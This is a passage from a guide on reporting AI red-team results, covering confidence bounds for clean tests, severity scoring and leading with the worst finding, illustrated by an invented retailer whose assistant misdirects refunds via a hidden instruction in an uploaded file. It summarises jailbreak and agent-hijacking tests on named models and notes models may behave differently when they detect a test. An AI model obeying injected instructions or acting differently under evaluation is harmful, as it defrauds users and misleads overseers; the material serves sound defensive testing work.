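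The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 is 93 to 100 percent, so the test supported the claim that R1 had almost no resistance to this attack on requests of this kind. It didn't show that R1 would fail against every attack, or that it was uniquely weak. In the same test, the attack succeeded on 48 of 50 requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or 96 percent, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. The sample was therefore too small to show which of the two models was more resistant. OpenAI's o1-preview was clearly more resistant than both, with the attack succeeding on 26 percent of requests.

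A more recent government report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives readers much more information. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, and the report covers another Chinese open-weight model. In one test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to try to hijack an AI agent. CAISI found that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2.

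CAISI started with 31 public attacks and picked the best one for each model, malicious task and hiding place. It made the choice on one set of scenarios and measured the success rate on another. Using the same scenarios for both would tend to inflate the reported rate, because the best score is partly luck. If 31 attacks all had a true success rate of 15 percent and testers tried each 40 times, the luckiest would typically succeed about 11 times, or 27 percent.

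"Never" also applies only to public attacks. In a second CAISI test, an automated system developed new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed US models. That test covered one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

Other results depended just as much on what CAISI asked the model to do. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to act as an agent and develop working attacks on software. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which a count of compliant answers would not have shown.

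CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. It tested the US models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. The comparison can help a company choose between a US service and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but it can't show which underlying model is more robust.

### Sentences that overclaim, and how to correct them

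Most overclaims leave out a condition, and testers can usually correct them with facts they already have. The summary can use a short form such as "6 of 40 attempts in staging," while the finding gives the interval and settings. The first five rows of this table use the invented retailer example.

| Overclaim | Corrected form |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends 15 percent of refunds to the wrong account. | One test file with a hidden instruction misdirected a refund in 6 of 40 attempts in staging (15 percent; 95 percent interval, 7 to 29 percent). |
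| An attacker who tries ten times has an 80 percent chance of success. | If tries are independent and each has a 15 percent chance, at least one of ten will succeed about 80 percent of the time. We did not test repeated tries without resets. |
| The jailbreak makes the assistant rude 75 percent of the time. | One tester, using the definition in the appendix, judged 30 of 40 replies rude. |
| The assistant is five times more vulnerable to jailbreaks than to hidden instructions. | The jailbreak produced rude text in 30 of 40 attempts, and the hidden instruction misdirected a refund in 6 of 40. The two rates measure different harms. |
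| The rival assistant is less secure. | The same file succeeded 10 times in 40 against the rival and 6 times in 40 against the current assistant. A difference this small could easily be chance. |
| Generation Exploitation is almost three times as effective as GCG. | Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 percent of requests when it could choose from 392 responses. GCG succeeded on 31 percent with one response each. |
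| DeepSeek R1 fails every safety test. | An automated attack succeeded on all 50 requests that Cisco drew from HarmBench (95 percent interval, 93 to 100 percent). |
| Nobody can hijack GLM-5.2. | The public attacks that CAISI selected did not hijack GLM-5.2. Attacks developed for a particular model are a separate test, in which GLM-5.2 held out less well than closed US models. |

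## Stating what a test with no failures shows

In the invented retailer example, the testers sent the assistant 300 harmful requests and none succeeded (result C). In their draft, they call the assistant "resistant to harmful requests." Other reports state that "no harmful outputs were observed," which may be true, but readers can easily take it to mean "the system is safe." An assistant that complied with an average of one in 200 harmful requests would still get through a 300-request test without a failure more than a fifth of the time.

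Red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts. A test with no failures can still be useful evidence if testers state how high the true failure rate could be and which attacks they tried.

### The highest rate that fits a clean result

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability

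(1 − p)^n

The upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence. For 95 percent confidence, testers find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

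p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For result C, that is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 0.99 percent. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, and it comes from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. (The Wilson formula, which suits tests with some successes, would put the upper end at 1.3 percent, because it leaves room for error in both directions.)

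The bound is an upper limit on the assistant's true rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be zero, and nothing in result C suggests that it is close to 1 percent. The retailer can still use the bound for planning. If people send the assistant 2,000 such requests a month, the result is compatible with up to about 20 of them succeeding.

"Such requests" needs a definition. If the retailer's testers drew their 300 requests at random from a collection of 5,000, the bound applies to that collection, with the model version and settings they used. Changing one setting can change the result. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to a single prompt and got no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0.

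### How much evidence a clean result provides

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs asks how much a test with no failures should change anyone's mind. Kaur compares two possible systems and asks which was more likely to produce that result.

An assistant that complies with 1 percent of harmful requests would pass a test of 300 requests about 5 percent of the time, and one that complies with 0.5 percent would pass about 22 percent of the time. The safer assistant is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to produce Result C, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An executive who initially thought the retailer was equally likely to have either assistant should now be 82 percent confident that it has the safer one.

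If the harm is ten times rarer, the comparison is between rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. The assistant with the higher rate would pass 74 percent of the time, and the one with the lower rate 86 percent. The ratio is only 1.16, so a pass should raise the executive's confidence from 50 to 54 percent. A clean result that is fairly strong evidence about a common harm is therefore almost no evidence about a rare one.

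Kaur uses this to build a table of how many attempts a test with no failures needs to support a given claim. In the table, "safer" means half the rate at the top of the column.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is twice as likely from the safer system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
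| The result is 10 times as likely from the safer system | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The result is 100 times as likely from the safer system | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Result C, with 300 attempts, is just enough to support the second claim at a rate of 1 percent. To support the same claim for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests, the retailer's testers would need about 3,000 attempts.

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, the result should be 100 times as likely from the safer system as from the unsafe one. A retailer worried about rude replies could accept a much lower ratio.

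No number of clean tests can cancel out a reproduced attack success, whatever the rate, but one of Kaur's comparisons is easy to misread as showing otherwise. In a test of 520 prompts, if attacks on the riskier of two systems succeed at a rate of 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single success. Both results favor the safer system in this case, because the riskier one would have produced about five successes. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a single success favors the riskier system and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

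### Checking that the test could have found a failure

A test can also find no failures because the attacks were poor. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, which means running the same attacks on a system known to have the weakness. The retailer's testers could send their 300 requests to a copy of the assistant with its safeguards removed. If 240 succeed there, the requests can work, and result C is evidence about the assistant. If none do, the requests fail even without safeguards, so result C tells the testers nothing about the assistant.

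Testers also need to know how often the attack succeeds against an acceptable system. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If an attack campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 percent against a safe one, a single campaign is nine times as likely to fail against the safe system. If the rates are 90 and 85 percent, it is only 1.5 times as likely. The rate for the safe system is harder to measure, because testers must first find a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

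Testers can check their detection methods in a similar way, by planting known flaws. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) did this for automatic checks on software built by AI agents. Of 61 planted defects in six categories, 14 got past the checks, including all seven planted tests that could never fail. None got past the repaired checks.

The judge is the most likely weak point in an AI security assessment. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. Testers can correct the upper bound by dividing it by the share of successes the judge catches. For result C, if the judge caught 76.4 percent of successes, the bound would rise from 1 to 1.3 percent.

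The correction depends on how many successes the judge misses, which nobody can measure on a system that produced none. The figure has to come from other systems, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that it carries over. The retailer's testers have only 300 answers, so they can avoid the problem by reading them all.

An assistant that refuses everything would also get a perfect score. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a tool that screens genetic designs for danger, calls a red-team result "uninterpretable" without a count of wrongful refusals. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, and the paper gives an upper bound of 1.03 percent on the wrongful refusal rate, assuming the requests are independent. This is a good way to report any zero. The paper also reports that the tool wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of 605 harmless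 genes.

### When 300 attempts count as fewer

The condition about independence matters because testers often write a few requests and reword each one many times. If the assistant refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information.

Suppose the retailer's testers had written 30 requests and reworded each to make ten versions. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of attempts by

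1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises to 1.9 percent. If all versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the correlation is 1. The testers then have only 30 independent attempts and a bound of 9.5 percent.

Kaur treats these adjusted numbers as approximations, and asks testers to report both the ordinary bound and one from a model that accounts for the clustering. But testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to take it from an earlier test with mixed results, or report the worst case.

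In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped similar prompts in four sets of attacks from the scanner Garak and found that the usual methods can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those extremes, result C would be equivalent to about 230 or 54 independent attempts, with bounds of 1.3 and 5.4 percent.

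Clustering doesn't always change a conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has 10,709 prompts that come from only 1,452 underlying harms. It repeated its analysis with related prompts grouped together, and its main result hardly changed. But that result was a large difference between averages, and an upper bound depends much more directly on the number of attempts.

An expert who sends 100 messages in an adaptive attack, choosing each after reading the last reply, has made one attempt by Kaur's count. A second attempt starts over with a different tester or a fresh random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Five failed campaigns of 100 messages are therefore five attempts, and the chance that the next campaign would succeed could still be as high as 45 percent. These campaigns may still be better evidence than 500 stock prompts if a positive control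 shows that such campaigns usually succeed against weak systems.

### Testing the argument's assumptions

The figures in Kaur's table depend on comparing each rate with half that rate. At 1 percent, testers need 458 attempts for a tenfold ratio. They would need only 230 if the alternative were a system that never fails, and about 2,300 if it were a system with a rate of 0.9 percent. The true harm rates are also assumptions, since published estimates for leading models are scarce.

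A stronger claim is that some harms are too rare for any feasible benchmark to rule out. Kaur takes 100,000 independent attempts as the most a benchmark can feasibly run. If the harm occurs less than about once in 72,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts without a failure can't even double the odds in favor of the safer system.

That limit depends partly on budget. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, more than three million per model, without using jailbreaks. Because the answers cover only 313 requests, they aren't three million independent attempts in Kaur's sense, but they do show how much a tester can miss by collecting only one answer per request.

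| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may be too high. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63 percent of requests. All four models are also small. But Broadwater (2026) reached a similar conclusion with far fewer repeats in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The four models in that study looked alike with three or fewer answers per prompt but differed with 20 to 100.

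Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to measure rare failures. They altered each model so that it misbehaved more often, then weighted each harmful answer based on how likely the original model was to produce it. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Importance sampling changes Kaur's limit but doesn't remove it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the retailer lacks if it rents its model from a provider. It also measures only the risk from requests that testers already know about. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so testers can't infer much about one wording from a low rate for another.

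Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If so, the positive control will overstate how well the attacks reveal failures, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### What developers' disclosures leave out

Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures that leading AI developers published between 2023 and May 2025, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Together, the nine documents gave exact counts of both harmful results and trials for only one measured outcome. None reported how far the trials depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and newer disclosures may be better.

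Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 3.1 percent. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

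Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each type of harm, and says that developers already hold the data to fill it in. That seems optimistic, because few will have run a positive control or tried the attacks on a system known to be acceptable. For most assessments, a shorter record would be enough. This one is for result C, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Help with fraud, violence or weapons, as the appendix defines them |
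| Attempts | 300 requests drawn at random from a collection of 5,000, each sent once in a new conversation |
| Successes | 0 |
| Judge | One tester, who read every answer |
| Upper bound | 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, if the requests are independent |
| Positive control | 240 of the 300 requests succeeded against a copy without safeguards |
| Wrongful refusals | 2 of 100 ordinary customer questions |
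| Conditions | Staging, temperature 0.7, October 13, 2026 |

Two systems that both complete a test with no failures aren't necessarily equally safe. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each system. The largest of eight public test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100.

### Listing the threats nobody tested

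An upper bound covers only the kind of attack that testers tried. If every request in result C was a single message, the 1 percent bound doesn't apply to long conversations. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* warns that safeguards may hold on the first turn but fail by the tenth or later.

Public test collections have the same limitation. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

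OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to decide the minimum coverage in advance and to report every threat category they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings." The Japan AI Safety Institute's narrower guidance lets testers choose attack scenarios to fit their time and budget, and drop some for ethical, legal or social reasons, but says they should still document in the report any high-risk scenarios they drop.

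Listing gaps is good advice, but calling them findings could cause confusion. A report that mixes them with demonstrated weaknesses may make an untested system look worse than a badly broken one. A separate list in the scope section is clearer. The retailer's could look like this:

| Threat in scope but not tested | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the company's help pages | The retailer had no test copy of the pages |
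| Harmful requests spread over a long conversation | The testers ran out of time |
| Requests in Spanish, which many customers use | No tester speaks Spanish |
| Attacks hidden in uploaded photos | The retailer switched on photo uploads after the test began |

The reasons help readers decide what to do. The retailer could fix the first gap in a day by copying the pages, while the third requires a different tester. The list should contain only threats that the client agreed to have tested. Testers should phone the client about any problems they notice outside the scope.

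### A sentence an executive can use

An executive who has to decide whether to release the assistant might object that all these caveats make a report useless. "We cannot rule out other vulnerabilities" is true of every test, and readers who see it on every page will learn to skip it.

The objection is fair for caveats that apply to every test, and the summary should leave those out. It should keep the caveats that could change the decision. These are usually the size of the test, the upper bound and the most important gap, and they fit into one sentence.

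| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| First draft | The assistant is resistant to harmful requests. |
| Too cautious | Testing cannot prove the absence of vulnerabilities, and results may vary with the model, settings, language and skill of the attacker. |
| Usable | None of 300 harmful requests succeeded, so the success rate for requests like these is probably below 1 percent, but we did not test long conversations. |

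The usable version is longer than the first draft, but it lets the executive decide what to do about the gap. The retailer may accept it if long conversations are rare, or pay for another day of testing if they are common.

Timm and colleagues reported a real clean result in much the same way. In July 2026, they tried 1,500 jailbreaks on four leading models, looking for any that worked on at least 75 percent of requests about a type of weapon or about cyberattacks. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote in their executive summary that this "does not guarantee security, but indicates a higher level of robustness" against common attacks.

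They also converted the result into money, which may mean more to an executive than a percentage. Finding one such jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of the two models that passed, they estimate with 95 percent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 per type of harm to find one, if one exists.

Those figures are for an attacker who uses the researchers' tools and method, and someone with a better method might pay less. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The two models may still have given some harmful answers despite the result of "none", because the test dropped a jailbreak for a type of harm if it worked on fewer than half of the first eight requests for that harm.

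When a report says only that testers "observed no harmful outputs," an executive can estimate the highest failure rate consistent with that result by asking how many attempts the testers made and dividing 3 by that number. If many of the attempts were rewordings, dividing 3 by the number of different requests gives a more cautious figure. A vendor that made 20 attempts has ruled out only failure rates above about 14 percent (the shortcut gives 15 because it is less exact for small tests). If the vendor can't say how many attempts it made, the sentence is no evidence of safety.

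## Rating severity and putting the most serious risk first

Once testers know how much each result shows, they have to decide which one to present first. They "bury the lead" when they put their most serious finding after less important material or describe it in words that make it sound minor. The retailer's testers did both in their first draft, which put the misdirected refunds (result A) on page 31 and rated them "medium."

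### How the worst finding ends up on page 31

Few testers put a serious flaw late in the report on purpose. Many write up findings as they go, so a flaw they find late in the test appears late in the report.

Sorting findings by category can have the same effect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document it published with the model, covers biological threats, cyber threats, AI self-improvement and safeguards, in that order. The contents list in Mowshowitz's newsletter review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), shows jailbreak results in sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6. A fixed order makes topics easier to look up, but it places results by category rather than by severity. Mowshowitz skipped the parts that looked as expected, but a less experienced reader wouldn't know which parts to skip.

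Templates can also push the main risk down the page. cph-sec recommends an executive summary that starts with what the testers examined and then covers critical risks. One sentence about scope does little harm, but testers can easily fill the first page with scope details.

Averages hide serious failures more completely. Across results A, B and C, the retailer's testers succeeded in 36 of 380 attempts. They could truthfully write that the assistant "resisted 91 percent of attacks" without revealing that one of those attacks steals money.

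### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their analysis to NASA on slides. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) criticized a slide with the reassuring title "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration." The engineers mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was an estimated 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in their test data. That is 640 times as large, although later analysis reduced the figure to 400. The engineers were relying on a model that nobody had checked against an impact of that size.

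Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, analyzed the slide for the Board. He noted that the engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from barely detectable to fatal. The Board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation."

The engineers' warning also got shorter as it moved up the hierarchy. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts, but the team managing the mission spent three minutes on the subject. An AI security report can shrink too when somebody turns 60 pages into one slide for the board of directors. The board may see only the report's first sentence, so that sentence should state the main risk.

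The slide was only one of many problems. Managers already believed that foam was not a danger, they refused a request for pictures of the wing, and emails from worried engineers never reached them. The slide dealt with the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, while the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. A clearer slide might not have saved the crew, but it would have shown managers how little the engineers knew about the damage.

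### Why success rate is a poor guide to order

The misdirected refunds in result A are more serious than the rude replies in result B because they give an attacker money. The jailbreak in result B only produces rude text for the person who worked to get it, who might post a screenshot and embarrass the retailer for a day. If the retailer's testers sorted their findings by success rate, though, the rude replies (30 of 40 attempts) would come well before the refunds (6 of 40).

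The likelihood of an attack depends on its success rate, but also on how many people would want to try it, what each attempt costs them and whether anyone would stop them. Uploading a file is free, so an attacker who fails can try again. A 15 percent success rate would be much more reassuring if the retailer locked the account after one failure.

The rate helps order findings that have the same consequence. If another file misdirected refunds in 20 of 40 attempts, it should come before the one in result A. Result B would also move up if ordinary customers got rude replies without a jailbreak, because the harm would reach people who hadn't asked for it.

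### From technical effect to business consequence

"Indirect prompt injection through file upload" describes result A accurately, but an executive can't tell from it what the retailer could lose. Testers can work that out by asking what an attacker gains, what the attacker needs first, who is harmed, and on what scale.

Assessors can't answer all of this alone, so the Japan AI Safety Institute leaves the system owner to cover the effect on the business in the final report. The owner also judges how likely a successful attack is and whether staff could respond to it. The details in this table, including the refund limit, are invented.

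| Question | Answer for result A | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | A refund paid to another account | Testers |
| What does the attacker need? | A customer account and a paid order | Testers |
| Who is harmed? | The retailer, or a customer who loses a refund | Testers and owner |
| How much could each success cost? | Up to $200, the most the assistant can refund without staff approval | Owner |
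| Could it happen many times? | Yes in staging, but fraud alerts might stop it on the live system | Testers and owner |

The testers can use the owner's figure to estimate the scale. If criminals placed 100 orders worth $200 each and tried the file ten times on every order, they would get about 80 refunds, or $16,000, and keep the goods. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the fraud team notices nothing.

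Testers should ask about such figures before they write the final report. In step 11 of the institute's guide, they discuss the likely damage and business impact with the departments concerned while analyzing the results. If the owner won't tell them the refund limit, they should write that they don't know it.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's guide to choosing testers treats reports that connect technical failures to business impact as a sign of a strong vendor. A buyer should still be suspicious of a precise dollar figure from a vendor that never asked about its business.

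### Minor findings that add up to a serious attack

Suppose the retailer's testers also find that the assistant accepts a name and an order number as proof of identity, and that customers can use the chat to change which account receives a refund. They rate both findings as low severity, the first because order numbers are hard to guess and the second because customers have to identify themselves before they can change anything.

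But the supplier's log store (result D) exposed names and order numbers. Anyone who copied them could pose as those customers and ask the assistant to send their refunds elsewhere, without a hidden instruction. The attack would still work with the copied data after the supplier closed the store. If the testers list the three problems separately, readers may never notice this attack.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) shows one way to look for such combinations. It draws each of an attacker's goals as a tree of the steps that lead to it, then scores whole paths through the tree. In its example, an attacker wants to change the treatment that a medical assistant recommends. On one branch, the attacker uses any of five ways to control what reaches the model, then carries out a direct or indirect prompt injection.

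A one-page sketch is probably enough for a small assessment. Testers can write down what each finding gives an attacker and what each attack requires, then look for matches. They should present a serious combination as a single finding near the front and state whether they tried the whole attack. The retailer's testers could try theirs in staging with invented customers. Until they do, they should describe the attack as likely, not confirmed.

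### Rating the refund attack under CVSS

A severity rating lets readers compare findings quickly, but the same flaw can get very different ratings. The most common scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical.

To calculate a base score under version 4.0, assessors choose from fixed options that Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists. For result A, the choices might be:

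| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker uses the retailer's website |
| Attack complexity | Low | The same file works again without changes |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack works in the normal setup |
| Privileges required | Low | Anyone can open a customer account |
| User interaction | None | The attacker uploads the file |
| Confidentiality and availability | None | The attack reveals no data and stops nothing |
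| Integrity | Low or high | The attacker changes where a payment goes |
| Effect on other systems | None | The assessor treats the refund system as part of the assistant |

The CVSS score is 5.3 (medium) if the assessor rates the loss of integrity as low, but 7.1 (high) if the assessor rates it as high because the attacker controls a payment. The "medium" in the testers' first draft was therefore defensible under CVSS, although the retailer learned very little from it.

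Other choices are debatable too. An assessor could argue that if an attack usually fails, it depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, which would lower the score. If the attacker hid the instruction in a fake warranty form that an honest customer uploads, the attacker would need no account, but the customer would have to act. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains that version 4.0 counts a deliberate step by the victim as "active" interaction.

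In a survey for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85 percent of evaluators considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80 percent still found it useful.

A base score also leaves out an organization's circumstances. CVSS has environmental metrics for these, but the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, doesn't provide them, so each organization has to add its own. The gap is more noticeable with AI systems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that an insider threat gets the same CVSS severity whether a company runs the model itself or uses somebody else's servers.

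*SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on skills for AI agents. The skills that exposed data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84, although an AI judge labeled them suspicious. The judge could be wrong, but testers shouldn't put a data leak at the back of a report just because its score is low.

### Two schemes designed for AI

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, starts with the CVSS score and raises it if the AI system can do more damage than ordinary software. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 19, 2026. The formulas are

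uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total adds up the scores for ten characteristics, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The retailer's assistant might get 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably. It might get 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its incomplete logs and its short-term memory. It gets 0 each for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself, which makes the total 5.

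The threat multiplier is 0.97, because a working attack exists but nobody has used it on the live system. The mitigation factor is 1 if defenses are weak or absent and 0.83 if they are partial.

| CVSS score for A | Uplift | AIVSS score, weak defenses | AIVSS score, partial defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 2.3 | 7.6 (high) | 6.3 (medium) |
| 7.1 | 1.4 | 8.5 (high) | 7.1 (high) |

The formula accounts for the assistant's ability to issue refunds on its own, which makes result A dangerous. But it also produces a lot of high scores. In OWASP's ten worked examples, one for each of its main risks, seven are rated critical and three high. Under CVSS alone, three were critical, three high, three medium and one low. High scores are unsurprising because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed weak defenses. Still, OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equal, which leaves seven of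 the ten risks tied for first place.

A severity rating doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first when most hazards share it. NASA had this problem before the loss of Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 5,396 hazards on the shuttle's list of critical items, and 4,222 of them (78 percent) had a top rating.

Microsoft (2023) introduced a simpler classification that uses levels instead of calculated scores. Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any action by the victim. If the victim has to do something, the rating is important, one level lower. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls the problem a content-related issue and assesses it separately.

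The fake warranty form would be rated "important" under this classification. An attacker who uploads the file from their own account needs no help from a victim, so the closest match is "critical". But that attacker isn't acting on behalf of another user, so a strict assessor might decide that Microsoft's table doesn't cover the case.

| Scheme | Result A (refunds) | Result B (rude text) |
|---|---|---|
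| CVSS 4.0 | Medium or high | 0, because no data or service is affected |
| AIVSS 0.8 | Usually high | 3.4 (low), counting only the factors that matter for text |
| Microsoft | Important or critical | Content-related issue |

The schemes disagree about how serious result A is, but all of them put it ahead of result B. Testers can use whichever scheme the client already has, as long as they name the version and show their choices. They should also explain the rating in one sentence, such as "High, because an attacker with a free account can take up to $200 per order." That sentence is more useful than the score when deciding which of two "high" findings to put first.

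OWASP also warns against averaging scores. If result A scores 8.5 and result B scores 3.4, the average is about 6, a medium rating that describes neither result.

### How wording changes ratings and decisions

Software companies increasingly consider using language models to sort vulnerability reports, so a report's wording may affect how a model sorts it before a person sees it. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to rate 240 bug bounty reports whose CVSS rating the vendor and researcher had already agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt chose the agreed level about half the time. Every combination rated at least 45 percent of the reports too high.

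The researchers traced many of the errors to how the reports were written. Report writers often describe what a flaw could lead to, and the models rated the flaw as if those consequences had already happened. The models also tended to assume the worst when information was missing.

One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A leading model scored the flaw 6.1 after inferring that an attacker could take over the account, which the report's author had never claimed. When Feng and colleagues rewrote the report to separate the author's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored it 4.2. Both scores are medium, and the researchers tried this on only four reports. The main test also used older models, such as GPT-4o. This is modest evidence that wording affects severity scores, but separating what happened from what could happen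 takes testers almost no effort.

Wording affects people's choices too. In *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit* (2024), Graf-Vlachy asked professional software developers to choose between a safe option and a gamble. The developers were more willing to gamble when the question described the outcomes as losses.

The retailer's executives face a similar choice. If the report describes turning off refunds only in terms of lost sales, they may be more tempted to leave refunds on and hope that nobody attacks. The owner should describe the likely costs and benefits of both options in the same terms.

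### Rewriting the retailer's summary

The first draft of the invented report opens with this summary:

> The team assessed the support assistant from October 12 to 16, 2026, using manual and automated methods. The assistant resists harmful requests, although a jailbreak produced inappropriate language in 75 percent of attempts. The team also noted ways to improve input validation.

The misdirected refunds have become "opportunities to improve input validation," and the log store is missing. The testers rewrite the summary with the owner's help:

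> An attacker could steal refunds by uploading a file with a hidden instruction. In staging, with the upload filter on, this made the assistant pay the wrong account in 6 of 40 attempts. The assistant can refund up to $200 per order without staff approval, and we don't know whether the live system's fraud alerts would catch the attack. The retailer needs to decide whether the assistant should keep issuing refunds until engineers fix the problem. A supplier's log store also exposed customer conversations until October 14. Anyone who copied the names and order numbers could probably pass the assistant's identity check and redirect those customers' refunds. None of 300 harmful requests succeeded, so the success rate for similar requests is probably below 1 percent, but we did not test long conversations. A jailbreak made the assistant rude in 30 of 40 attempts.

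The first sentence now gives the consequence, the rate and the conditions. An executive who reads only that paragraph also knows what to decide. The testing dates and methods can go in their own sections.

The testers put the log store second because the supplier has closed it and the retailer's compliance officer is already working on it, while nobody has decided what to do about refunds. Putting the log store first would also be reasonable, since it exposed real people's data.

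### Does leading with the worst result exaggerate?

A system owner might object that the new summary makes a mostly sound assistant look broken. The assistant refused all 300 harmful requests, yet executives first read about an attack that failed in 34 of 40 attempts on a test system.

Testers can have reasons to exaggerate a flaw's severity. Feng and colleagues note that bug bounties typically pay more for severe flaws. A testing firm may also worry that a client who sees no critical findings will feel the money was wasted.

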